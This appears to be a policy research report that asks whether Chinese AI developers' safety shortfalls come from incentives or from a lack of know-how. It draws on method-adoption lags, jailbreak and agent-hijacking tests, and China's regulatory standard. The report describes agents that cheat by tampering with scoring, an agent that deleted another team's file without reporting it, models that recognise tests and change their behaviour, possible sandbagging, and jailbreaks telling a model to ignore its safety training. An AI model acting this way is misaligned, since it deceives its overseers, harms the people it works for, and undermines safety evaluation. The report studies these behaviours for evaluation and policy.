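The table gives the adoption lag for five safety methods and, below them, two capability methods for comparison. The true lags would be shorter if developers used these methods earlier without disclosing it.

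| Method | Published | First documented Chinese use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles (Anthropic) | December 2022 | Alibaba's Qwen2, July 2024 | 19 months |
| Guard models (Meta's Llama Guard) | December 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, September 2025 | 21 months |
| Training models to reason about safety rules (OpenAI) | December 2024 | None known by December 2026 | 24 months so far |
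| Checking replies token by token (Anthropic) | January 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, September 2025 | 8 months |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | August 2025 | Tencent's Hy4, November 2026 | 15 months |
| *Capability:* reasoning models (OpenAI's o1) | September 2024, without the method | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| *Capability:* DeepSeek's sparse attention | September 2025 | Tencent's Hy4 preview, August 2026 | 11 months |

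Each lag is for the Chinese developer that adopted the method fastest, and a typical developer may be much slower. Alibaba accounts for three of the four safety methods that a Chinese developer has documented using.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model using written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles. It also uses them to choose the better of two answers, which replaces much of the human rating in ordinary training (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes principles to follow and to avoid, which the team used to generate both good and bad answers for training.

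DeepSeek adopted the same method five months after Alibaba, but apparently for a different purpose. Anthropic had developed the method largely to make models harmless. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), having V3 vote on its own answers significantly improved its results in subjective evaluations, which measure general quality. That passage does not mention safety. DeepSeek therefore knew a safety method well enough to use it at full scale, and the benefit it reported was a better product, as the incentive explanation predicts.

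Dating Alibaba's guard models from the release of Qwen3Guard makes the company look slightly later than it was. Alibaba Cloud's *What is AI Guardrails* (2025) shows that the company was offering a service to detect risks in AI prompts and replies by July 2025, two months before Qwen3Guard came out. Chinese internet companies had also been filtering content for years before the term "guard model" was used.

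Alibaba released Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges a reply token by token, eight months after Anthropic published its own version of the technique. Alibaba took 21 months to adopt the basic idea of a guard model, even though judging a finished text is easier. The longer delay therefore looks more like a matter of priorities than of know-how, although Alibaba may also have spent some of those months acquiring the skills.

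The clearest gap in the table is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a reasoning model written safety rules and training it to think through the relevant ones before answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this was the first method to train reasoning models for safety on selected examples of reasoning, and several academic groups soon followed it. One of them showed in *STAR-1* (2025), four months after OpenAI's paper, that about 1,000 examples were enough for a version of the method. No Chinese developer is known to have documented using the method in a released model, though some may have used it without saying so.

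The starting date for removing dangerous material from training data is the least certain. The idea is older than August 2025, when the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed test of it on open-weight models. The date of Chinese adoption rests on Tencent's statement, reported in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), that it limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content.

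### Why capability methods spread faster

The four months from o1 to R1 are not comparable to the lags of 19 and 21 months. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, so DeepSeek had no method to adopt. DeepSeek was also already working on similar ideas before o1 came out, and in February 2024 it published a reinforcement learning algorithm for mathematical reasoning that it later used to train R1. R1 was therefore at least partly a parallel invention, and developing it took much longer than four months. DeepSeek did learn from o1 that the approach worked, which made a large investment much less risky.

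DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation a model needs to handle long texts, is a fairer comparison because the company published the technique. In the *Hy4 Preview* model card, Tencent credits DeepSeek and GLM as the inspiration for its design. The lag was 11 months, not much shorter than the 15 months for removing dangerous data.

Both of those methods also have to wait for a new flagship model, because a company cannot change the architecture of a finished model or easily remove what it has already learned. Some of the delay is therefore the time between model generations. A company can put a guard model in front of an existing product at any time, so the 21-month delay for guard models is better evidence of low priority than the 15-month delay for data removal, even though the two numbers are close.

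### Who runs the guard models

A developer can build a guard model without using it to protect users. Alibaba screens every request to its hosted models and every reply by default, according to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, but it does not say there which model it uses for the screening.

Alibaba Cloud uses Qwen3Guard in an optional service on its Model Studio platform. Customers must activate and authorise the service, add an instruction to each call, and pay by the amount of text checked. They can switch off most categories of risk, but not certain "red-line" ones. The listed categories include several kinds of political content, superstition and five religions, and none is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons. So Alibaba has put its guard model into a commercial product, but mainly to control content.

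None of this protects people who download a model and run it themselves, or their users. Tencent's card for the Hy4 preview has detailed instructions for running the model and lists some known faults, such as reasoning for longer than necessary, but it does not mention safety tests or a guard model. Someone who follows the instructions runs Hy4 without a guard unless they add one. This is normal for open-weight models. Meta also publishes its guard models separately, so the difference from OpenAI or Anthropic here is partly due to open versus closed release.

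The smallest Qwen3Guard model has been downloaded 3.1 million times from Hugging Face, according to PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*. This suggests demand for a free guard model, though not necessarily from many users, since one company's automated systems can download the same file thousands of times. The figure does not show who the users are, whether any are Chinese developers, or whether they run the model in products or only in experiments.

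At least one other Chinese company, Huawei, has used Qwen3Guard in research. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) used it to judge whether the replies of 32 open-weight models were harmful, and appeared within four months of Qwen3Guard's release. Chinese engineers can evidently adopt a guard model quickly when it is useful to them.

### Refusals without adoption

A model can refuse harmful requests even if its developer never adopted a safety method. Developers often train models on text written by other models, either deliberately, which is called distillation, or by accident, as DeepSeek may have done, because the web now contains many chatbot answers. If that text includes refusals, the new model learns to refuse too.

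A refusal is therefore weak evidence of either know-how or motive. Refusals inherited from a Western model could also hide a gap, because a company that had done no safety work of its own might still score respectably on a simple test.

However, models do not always inherit refusals. Li and colleagues tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and found that they were generally less safe than the models DeepSeek had started from. One, based on Meta's Llama, was about seven times as likely as the original to give way to a particular kind of attack. This suggests that examples chosen to teach reasoning can weaken a model's existing refusals. The result does not show what happens when a developer copies a Western model, because the teacher was R1. If a developer copied mostly maths and code from a Western model, its own model would probably inherit few refusals, though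 it might inherit many from ordinary conversations.

### Does skill explain the lags?

The main objection to the incentive explanation is that safety methods may need more tacit skill than capability methods, so slow adoption may reflect slow learning. This objection is hard to apply to guard models. The Qwen team trained its guard model with supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on labelled examples, a routine task for every serious developer. Training R1 was much harder. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, describes a first version trained by reinforcement learning without labelled examples and a final version trained in several alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that can do this has the engineering skill to train a small classifier.

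The objection is stronger for removing dangerous material from training data. Someone has to decide which documents would help an attacker, and for biological weapons that decision requires knowledge that governments restrict. Mistakes are also expensive, because the developer may discover them only after training the whole model.

Skill may also be concentrated in a few companies. For the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), Korean developers tested several models on 224 hostile prompts in Korean. With reasoning switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers to 22% of them and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 to 66%. With reasoning on, the figures were 21% and 41%. The test was small, and neither company is likely to prioritize Korean, but factors the two companies share, such as their distance from American laboratories, can't easily explain so large a difference. Li and colleagues also found large differences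 between model families, and suggest that these may reflect both how much each institution invests in safety and how mature its training methods are. If so, know-how and incentives each explain part of the shortfall.

The lags slightly favour the incentive explanation. As a rough guess, they might be one and a half times as likely if incentives are the main cause as if know-how is, which would raise a 50% belief in the incentive explanation to 60%. DeepSeek's use of written principles to improve quality and Alibaba's quick work on the streaming guard point towards incentives more clearly than the averages do. The main reason for caution is that the companies publish safety results for so few models that they may well leave safety methods out of their technical reports too.

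Since September 2025, any Chinese developer has been able to download Qwen3Guard, a free guard model that works well in Chinese. This removes most of the know-how barrier for this one safeguard, which makes it easier to test whether companies lack know-how or incentives. If a company's hosted service still had no comparable check a year later, the likely reasons would be cost or lack of interest. The test works only if developers disclose which safeguards they run, and even Alibaba, which made Qwen3Guard, does not name the model behind its default screening. The test may also become less useful if TC260, China's main AI standards body, issues a standard on guardrails, because companies may then add guard models to meet government expectations. TC260 listed safety guardrails among its priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

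## What outside tests of Chinese models show

Outside testers do not depend on what a developer publishes about its models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and ask it the same questions as its rivals. But tests only measure how a model behaves. When a model answers a dangerous question, they can't show whether its developer was unable to prevent this or did not try.

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

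The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests American and Chinese models side by side. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai had released about three weeks earlier, on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyberattack skills, safeguards or the security of agents.

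CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Much security work is legitimate, so it gave each request a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions. For each model, the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When a jailbreak did get an answer from GLM-5.2, it often made that answer less detailed and so less useful to an attacker.

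The result was very different when the tasks did not state a malicious purpose. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent, taking many steps on its own with software tools, on ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, and it never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten without refusing about 6% of the time.

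But a second Chinese model, Kimi K3, behaved the same way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's newest model did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The test included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

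GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate, so wrong answers counted as much as right ones.

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do the attacker's work. CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and set four malicious goals. For each goal and hiding place, CAISI used one set of examples to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood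 more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, in five runs.

This pattern may depend on who is harmed by each failure. When someone hijacks an agent, the victim is often the customer who runs it, so a developer that sells agents has a commercial reason to prevent it. When someone misuses a model for biology, the victims are strangers. GLM-5.2 was strong on the first problem and well behind the American models on the second, as the incentive explanation predicts. The know-how explanation can also account for the biology result, because governments restrict the relevant expertise. It fits the hijacking result less well, because defending agents is hard and a company that can do it has at least some safety skills. The 31 attacks were public, though, so Z.ai may have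 trained the model to resist those in particular.

### Models, filters and hosts

CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without extra safeguards, as someone who downloads them would. It tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, including any subject-specific filters their developers had added. The scores therefore describe the Chinese models alone but the American models together with any added filters.

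This is a fair picture of what an attacker would face, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company can train a model to refuse, because a filter can make up for weak training. CAISI warns that tests of the companies' own online services might give different results, especially for safeguards. It also points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove all its refusals, so prompting alone shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it.

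In an audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal (2026) of Anzen Research got very different results from two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and reasoning switched on. The other used the released weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning switched off. Agarwal therefore considers single scores too unstable for policy use. Because the set-ups differed in three ways at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filter.

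### Chinese developers compared with each other

Comparing Chinese developers with one another avoids some of these problems, because they work under the same national laws and can read the same papers. The most striking differences come from tests that Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI governance software, ran in late 2025. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports that the company gave each model about 300 prompts, some harmful or borderline and others neutral. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores mostly describe older ones.

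| Model | Developer | Safe responses | Jailbreaks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |

The 58-point gap between MiniMax and Moonshot is too large to be chance, because even if only 100 of the prompts were jailbreaks, the margin of error on Moonshot's 42% would be about ten points either way. The three-point gap between DeepSeek and Qwen3 VL could easily be chance.

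MiniMax's result is hard to explain if all Chinese companies lack know-how. If distance from American laboratories held them all back, a start-up with far less money than Alibaba would be unlikely to match Anthropic. Some companies may still lack know-how, since MiniMax may have had a few experienced people whom Moonshot lacked.

MiniMax may also have needed less skill than its score suggests. Its model could have learned to refuse from text generated by Western models, or it could refuse too much, as Alibaba's small test model did at first. Holistic AI also used neutral prompts, but the scores Kerravala gives do not show how often each model refused them.

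Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, withstood 32% of jailbreaks, while its Qwen3 VL 32B, released that October, withstood 84%. Alibaba may have learned a good deal between the two releases, and it may also have put more effort into the later model. Either way, knowing which company made a model reveals little about how safe it is, and a ranking of companies based on one model each could easily change with the choice of model.

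More recent results are better evidence about priorities. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes tests by Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published in June 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 withstood a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not. DeepSeek had had years to learn about this attack, and two of its Chinese rivals had dealt with it, so its failure looks more like neglect than inability. Moonshot's success cannot be compared directly with its 42% from the year before, because Holistic AI used many attacks and this was one.

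Clement Neo, who founded the laboratory, also thinks priorities are the main difference between the countries. In Neo's view, companies like Anthropic have invested heavily in research on misaligned behaviour, while Chinese developers have concentrated on capability benchmarks. Neo tests both groups' models, but those tests did not measure how either group spends its money.

Chinese organisations test models too. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which presents the platform's first results from 2025, it covers 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of control. The 2025 results show that all four risks had risen sharply over the previous year.

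Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety was not. These findings are compatible because new abilities can make a model more dangerous even as its safeguards improve. Both trends concern developers in general, so they do not measure how far Chinese developers in particular fall short.

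The platform's existence may be more useful than its scores for judging whether know-how or incentives explain the safety shortfall. A Chinese non-profit can run tests in all four areas, including biology and chemistry, where the case for a know-how gap is strongest because knowledge is restricted. Its tests may not establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a developer that wanted a first check on these risks could get one from an organisation in Beijing.

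### American models as a control

If weak safety scores came mainly from conditions in China, American models should score similarly to one another and mostly better than Chinese ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the American security start-up Gray Swan, offers a way to check this. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the scoring or breaking a rule to reach its goal.

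*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which Gray Swan gave each of 20 models 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

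Among American models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences among the best models mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance.

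Gray Swan's tests did include Chinese models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. Faisal puts the four open-weight models between 16.6% and 44.1%. The Chinese models therefore fall well inside the American range. The Future of Life Institute's grades showed a similar overlap.

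Cheating rates differ as much among Google's own models as between models from different countries. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's line of faster and cheaper models. Google may have learned how to prevent cheating between the two generations. That is less likely to explain why Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than Neon, in 18.6% of runs. Gray Swan's reports on the two Gemini 4 models are dated only six days apart, in November 2026, and Google had much the same know-how for both. The difference could come from the models' size, or from how much training and testing each received.

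Cheating is also where the know-how explanation is strongest. An agent that fakes success on a coding task annoys the customer and spoils the developer's training, so developers have a commercial reason to stop it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai studied the problem while training that model in 2026 and tried to prevent it. It also used an automated grader only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. In October, Concordia AI reported on how DeepSeek limits cheating by its agents. If Gray Swan's poor score for Z.ai is for GLM-5.3, the company tried and largely failed, which suggests a lack of skill. If the score is for an earlier model, it doesn't show how well the new training worked.

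OpenAI and Anthropic have not stopped their models from cheating either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute took banned shortcuts, including models from both companies. The institute counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. It used another AI model to search the records of the runs for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model can miss some. Gray Swan used different tasks and its own definition of cheating, so a Chinese model's score in one of these tests cannot be compared with an American model's score in the other.

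The number of attempts matters in a similar way. Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons give the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a service can block a user who keeps trying, but nobody can block a person who runs an open-weight model at home. A model can therefore look safe in a test that counts single attempts and unsafe in one like CAISI's, which picks the best of 30 jailbreaks.

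Gray Swan has some conflict of interest. It pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. That work does not seem to have helped Nvidia's results. In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, thousands of people tried to break 24 models. Their attempts succeeded most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%) and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

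### When a model recognises the test

All these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article from the team behind the International AI Safety Report, says that some models can now identify evaluations and adjust their behaviour, although the consequences outside the laboratory remain unclear.

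Neo Research measured models' awareness of being tested using a test developed by Anthropic, in which a fictional scenario threatens a model's goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to close to American levels within a few months, as their general abilities improved. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

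According to The Next Web, the researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so it is not a sign of greater honesty. V4 Pro sometimes identified a scenario as probably fictional in its reasoning, but it did not consistently act on this.

There is some doubt about what the percentages mean. The Next Web reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in 60% of cases. The announcement of Clement Neo's talk, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, says only that the model showed awareness in 60% of test instances. The second reading is safer, because a model can notice a test without changing its answers.

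If awareness does change behaviour, it can reorder the models. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share a of cases, misbehaves at rate h when it does not, and always behaves well when it does. The rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is then:

observed rate = (1 − a) × h

The table applies this to four models that, by assumption, would all misbehave in 20% of real cases.

| Model | Awareness | Misbehaviour in real use (invented) | Misbehaviour in the test |
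|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | about 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 20% | 17% |

If models behaved better when they recognized a test, Claude would appear to misbehave about a quarter as often as DeepSeek even if the two were equally bad. Claude was the most test-aware model in this comparison, so the effect would exaggerate the Chinese shortfall. It would also make Chinese models seem to improve as they got better at spotting tests. If that happened with the models Concordia monitors, the lack of progress it found in loss-of-control safety could hide a decline.

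Giving every company's models the same test does not remove the distortion, because some models recognise the test more often than others. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations of harmful behaviour by agents on models from six companies, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It was looking for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions, so the results do not show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

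Awareness of being tested probably matters less when the test is simply whether a model refuses a harmful request. Someone who wants help with a weapon may type much the same question as a tester, so the model has little basis for telling them apart. CAISI's results on biology questions are therefore more trustworthy in this respect than tests that rely on an elaborate fictional story. But a model that recognises a test of its abilities might deliberately do badly and seem less dangerous than it is.

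### Comparisons that hold know-how fixed

A low score by itself can show how large a shortfall is, provided the set-ups match, but it seldom shows the cause.

Comparisons within one company at one time are more informative because its staff have the same skills in both cases. The best example, Google's two Gemini 4 models, shows that a company can release models that differ greatly in safety while its know-how hardly changes. It cannot show that Chinese companies do so for the same reason. GLM-5.2's differing results on hijacking and biology come close to such a comparison for a Chinese company, although the two tasks call for different expertise.

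Comparisons between Chinese companies control for less, because tacit skill may be concentrated in a few of them. MiniMax's high score and DeepSeek's failure against an old jailbreak favour incentives, while the trouble Z.ai and others have with agents that cheat favours know-how. As a rough guess, the results together are 1.2 times as likely if incentives are the main cause as they are if know-how is. That would raise the probability that incentives are the main cause from 60%, the estimate based on adoption lags, to about 64%.

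Agarwal's audit suggests a better experiment. Moonshot has a working safeguard, a filter on its own service, but people who download Kimi K3 do not get it. Testing the model on the same servers with and without the filter, keeping reasoning on both times, would show how much protection Moonshot can provide when it chooses to. It would not show why Moonshot chooses to filter its own service. Possible reasons include its reputation and Chinese law, which holds companies responsible for services they open to the public.

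## Where Chinese rules already require testing

Chinese rules require developers to test their public AI services for political, discriminatory and otherwise illegal content, but not for most frontier risks. The same company and staff therefore have a strong reason to do one kind of safety work and a weaker reason to do another. If a company's models do well only on the regulated risks, a general lack of skill is a poor explanation for its shortfalls on the others. This is a natural experiment, a comparison set up by events rather than by researchers. It is imperfect because the government did not choose the regulated risks at random, and some of them may be easier to handle.

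### How a service gets approved

Seven national authorities jointly issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services open to the public in mainland China and do not cover internal research, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

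*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes two registration tracks, one for algorithms and one for large models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a 2025 national standard is the benchmark for large models in practice, although it is officially only a recommendation.

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal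 rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine.

Each provider assembles its own test material, for which the standard sets minimum sizes and pass marks.

| Material | Minimum size | Updated | Sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | None | None |
| Questions that could draw out risky content | 2,000 | Monthly | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
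| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses everything about China would fail. Meeting both refusal limits takes some of the tacit skill that Chinese companies lack, according to the know-how explanation.

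The standard also calls for providers to check user inputs with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and to filter all training data for illegal or "unhealthy" content. Chinese developers were slow to document the same two techniques, guard models and data filtering, for dangerous knowledge.

The developers know these rules well. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all belong to organisations that helped draft the standard. They could also use a free test suite for generative AI services that two other drafters, Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, published in 2024 and that *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) cites. How strictly regulators apply the standard is less certain. CSET doubts that they can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

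### Answers to political questions

For the China Media Project, Alex Colville examined sample test questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies had helped to write. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a request that the set classes as undermining national unity. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave stock statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added praise for official initiatives.

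Larger audits found a similar pattern. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 with 646 politically sensitive prompts through DeepSeek's own service. Some prompts returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", which points to a filter outside the model. But DeepSeek also seems to have trained refusals into the model itself, so users who download it would get them too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's political censorship carries over to models distilled from it, which a filter on DeepSeek's service could not cause.

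Models developed outside China also refuse some political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to each developer's home audience.

The most precise evidence comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models with requests that were identical except for one political detail. Chinese models refused substantially more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research, which found that Chinese censors care more about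 collective action than about criticism.

Making a model more cautious overall would not produce this pattern, because changing the country named in a request does not generally make the request more dangerous. Liu and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute the pattern to regulation, since Chinese models also differ in training data and design. State media in the training data can make a model's answers more favourable to the government without anyone intending it.

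That caution also applies to a test by CAISI, the US government body that assessed GLM-5.2. In late 2025 it measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The Chinese rate was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Moonshot may have concentrated on Chinese because its regulator reads that language, or the Chinese training text may have contained more official material.

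### The same companies on dangerous requests

DeepSeek's R1 gives the clearest comparison within one model. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom tested R1 with questions modelled on the official risk list. It refused 94% of the questions on violations of values, more than any of the other 13 models in the comparison. But the paper also cites an earlier Cisco test in which R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. Some of the gap reflects the test method rather than the subject of the questions, because Cisco measured how well R1 resisted attacks, while China Unicom mostly measured how it answered risky questions.

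China Unicom's results also differ widely between categories on the official list. R1 refused only 32% of the questions on discrimination, although the rules cover discrimination as well as politics. All 14 models refused questions on values more often than questions on discrimination, but the gaps were widest for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, at more than 60 percentage points each. Incentives can easily explain this, because a political mistake is probably more dangerous for a Chinese company than a prejudiced answer. However, refusal may be the wrong measure for discrimination, since a model can answer a question about prejudice responsibly. The researchers counted no harmful answers from R1 in this part of the test.

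R1 was also worse at recognising content that violated values than at refusing it. It scored 65% on multiple-choice questions testing this recognition, the lowest of 12 models. DeepSeek had apparently trained R1 to avoid certain subjects but not to judge them well.

None of the 14 models would have met the standard's 95% refusal threshold on China Unicom's questions. The best, an Alibaba model, refused 78%. A company can still pass its official assessment, because it assembles its own questions and can put a filter in front of the model. Registration is therefore weak evidence that the model itself is safe, even for the risks on the list.

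Moonshot and Z.ai show a similar contrast, but across different models. CAISI found heavy censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. About eight months later, in the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations "without pushback", according to Forkast. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 avoided Colville's question about cultural programmes, but GLM-5.2, released the following year, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

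Z.ai has trained its models to refuse some requests that the official list does not name, though. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, as the previous section described. The list's first category ends with a catch-all for other content that laws prohibit, which could cover help with hacking. But Z.ai may have added these refusals for its own reasons, in which case the incentive gap would be smaller than the contrast with politics suggests.

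### Is refusing a topic the easy part?

Teaching a model to refuse a plain request for a nerve agent uses the same methods as teaching it to refuse to help organise a protest. Engineers collect examples, label them and reward the right response. The company needs someone who can recognise harmful requests, but for openly malicious ones it can start from public collections such as HarmBench, which supplied Cisco's 50 prompts. The political results are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers could teach their models simple refusals of harmful requests.

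Refusing well is harder when the same request can be innocent or malicious. A model can spot a reference to China from a few words, but it usually cannot tell whether someone who wants to exploit a browser flaw is a criminal or a security engineer, and a coding model that refused both would lose customers. Chinese developers have not fully solved this problem in politics either. Liu and colleagues found that the developers' models refused some harmless criticism of the government even though they could tell criticism from organising. The strictest models were also not the hardest to get round, so a company whose model passes a test with ordinary questions has not necessarily learned to resist attackers.

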